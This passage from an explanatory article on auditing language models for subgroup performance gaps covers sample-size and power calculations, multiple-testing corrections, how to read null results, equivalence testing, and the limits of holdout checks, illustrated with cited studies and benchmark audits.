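n = (z₁ + z₂)² · (v₁ / p + v₂ / (1 − p)) / d²

Here *p* is the subgroup's share of the data and *d* is the true gap. For an error rate *e*, the variance *v* is e(1 − e). The value of z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power.

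Suppose the error rate is 50% in the subgroup and 40% elsewhere, so the variances are 0.25 and 0.24. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. If the subgroup makes up half the data, the audit needs

7.85 × (0.25 / 0.5 + 0.24 / 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 770 examples

If the auditor tests 40 subgroups with a Bonferroni correction, the significance level falls to 0.00125 and z₁ rises to 3.23. The table also includes the rule from the first section that requires a p-value below 0.05 in each half of the data.

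| Rule | Subgroup is 50% of the data | Subgroup is 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 0.05 | 770 | 4,120 |
| 40 tests, Bonferroni at 0.05 | 1,620 | 8,700 |
| 40 tests, p below 0.05 in each half | 2,020 | 10,830 |

Running 40 tests instead of one roughly doubles the number of examples needed, while testing a small subgroup instead of a large one multiplies it by more than five. The size of the smallest subgroup of interest therefore matters more than the number of tests. All three benchmark samples in the JANUS study were much too small for even the easiest case in the table.

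Some metrics need still more data. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that an audit comparing how often a model detects a condition can use only the people who have it. If 20% of patients are ill, an audit of missed cases needs five times as many patients, or about 20,600 for one test of a 5% subgroup with the same rates.

An auditor who can easily identify subgroup members can sample more of them, and then needs correct answers for fewer examples. With equal numbers from the 5% subgroup and everyone else, 770 examples are again enough for one test. The auditor would have to search about 7,700 examples to find 385 members, but would need correct answers for only 770. This works well for a property that software can detect, such as a question's length or language, but not for a group that nobody has recorded.

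At the other extreme, a subgroup can be too small for any result to be conclusive, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes. If a model gets half of all questions wrong, it will get every question in a subgroup of four wrong by chance one time in 16, so even a 100% error rate would not be significant at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, the subgroup would need at least ten questions, all answered wrong, for a significant result.

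### Reading a null result

Roy and colleagues list three possible explanations when an audit finds nothing: there is no gap, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. The audit's output looks the same in each case. In their simulated health data, a method for diagnosing the cause of gaps was right in all 144 ordinary cases. When they gave it the wrong proxy columns, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the gap and gave no warning.

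The null result on MuSiQue is only weak evidence against a 15-point gap. JANUS confirms nothing in about 97% of audits without any real patterns, and it fails to confirm a 15-point gap in about 90% of audits that have one. If a reader initially thinks a property is equally likely to have no gap or a 15-point gap, a null result raises the probability of no gap from 50% to only about 52%. A null result from an audit with 80% power and a 5% false-finding rate would raise it to about 83%.

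A confidence interval gives the same information more directly. Even if Claude had made errors at the same rate on two halves of the 150 MuSiQue questions, the 95% interval for the true gap in error rates would run from about −16 to +16 percentage points. Reporting that interval would be more informative than reporting "nothing confirmed".

An auditor who claims equal performance needs evidence that the gap is small, as Cherian and Candès require for their certificates. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends *equivalence testing*, in which the auditor assumes that the gap is at least as large as a chosen tolerance unless the data give good evidence that it is smaller. If both groups have a true error rate of 40%, showing that the gap is within 10 points takes about 820 examples in total when the subgroup makes up half the data, and 4,330 when it makes up 5%. A tolerance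 of 5 points requires four times as many.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) applied similar reasoning to their company's product in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*. The product uses language models to recommend whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or send the request for further review. The researchers counted a disagreement with a nurse's decision as an error and set a tolerance of 5 points in advance.

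For sex, they had 6,505 cases and a 95% interval for the gap of −1.7 to +0.7 points, well within the tolerance. For race, they had 920 cases. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, and the interval for the gap was −4.8 to +3.7 points, just inside the tolerance. But the test had only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, and the intervals extended beyond the tolerance once they accounted for differences in the medical guidelines applied. They called the result inconclusive. The adjusted intervals are a better reason for caution than the test's low power, because an interval inside the tolerance is evidence of a small gap whatever the power.

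The rule in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* certifies a model when a test finds no significant gap. The p-value for race was 0.80, so the system would have passed under this rule.

### What a holdout set cannot repair

A holdout check assumes that the auditor chose the descriptors without seeing the holdout errors. Suppose an auditor reads all of a model's errors, notices many questions about contracts, and only then splits the data. Each half will probably contain some of the errors that suggested the idea, so the gap will tend to appear in both. JANUS requires any errors used to suggest descriptors to come from examples outside both sets.

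If the auditor saw only the discovery errors, the holdout gap is still a fair estimate, but the decoy threshold is not a fair test. The auditor picked the descriptors because errors seemed more common among the examples they match, and the decoys were not picked this way. Screening out false findings then depends mostly on the holdout check, and the 10-point rule is too weak for that.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use a stronger check in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their method compares a language model's responses before and after a change to the model. One language model reads some of the responses and describes a possible difference between the two sets. Another uses that description to judge responses to new prompts, and the researchers test its scores with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

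They also keep all the responses to one prompt on the same side of the split, because related examples can make chance patterns look real. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions about each document, and one unusually confusing document happens to be long. If its questions fall in both halves, the "long document" group will have a performance gap in both, based on a single document. Shuffling individual questions to make decoys would also understate how much gaps vary by chance. The auditor should split and shuffle whole documents.

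In Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, allowing for questions that share a passage roughly tripled the standard error of a model's average score on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The standard error rose from 0.44 points, calculated as if the questions were independent, to 1.34. The 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. A subgroup defined by a property of the passage, such as its length, would provide similarly less information than its number of questions suggests. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, includes this adjustment, along with power calculations and corrections for multiple tests.

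A holdout set also comes from the same source as the discovery set, so it can't show whether a pattern will persist when the inputs change. The LongBench audit covered only the benchmark's shorter documents, and Claude had to give a short answer or pick an option. Its errors might follow different patterns on longer documents, or if it could reason in writing before answering.

The choice of inputs can also hide a difference completely. Pope and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences passed. On sentence-completion prompts, mostly about people and other named subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, and the altered model gave vaguer and less accurate answers. An audit using only the first set of prompts would have found no side effects, even with a perfectly clean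 holdout set.

Auditors can watch for new gaps after deployment, but the alarm threshold is hard to calibrate. Roy and colleagues simulated a monitor that raises an alarm when the gap between patient groups grows. Its false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which simulated patients it happened to monitor than on the disease, so a threshold that worked for one set of patients did not carry over to another.
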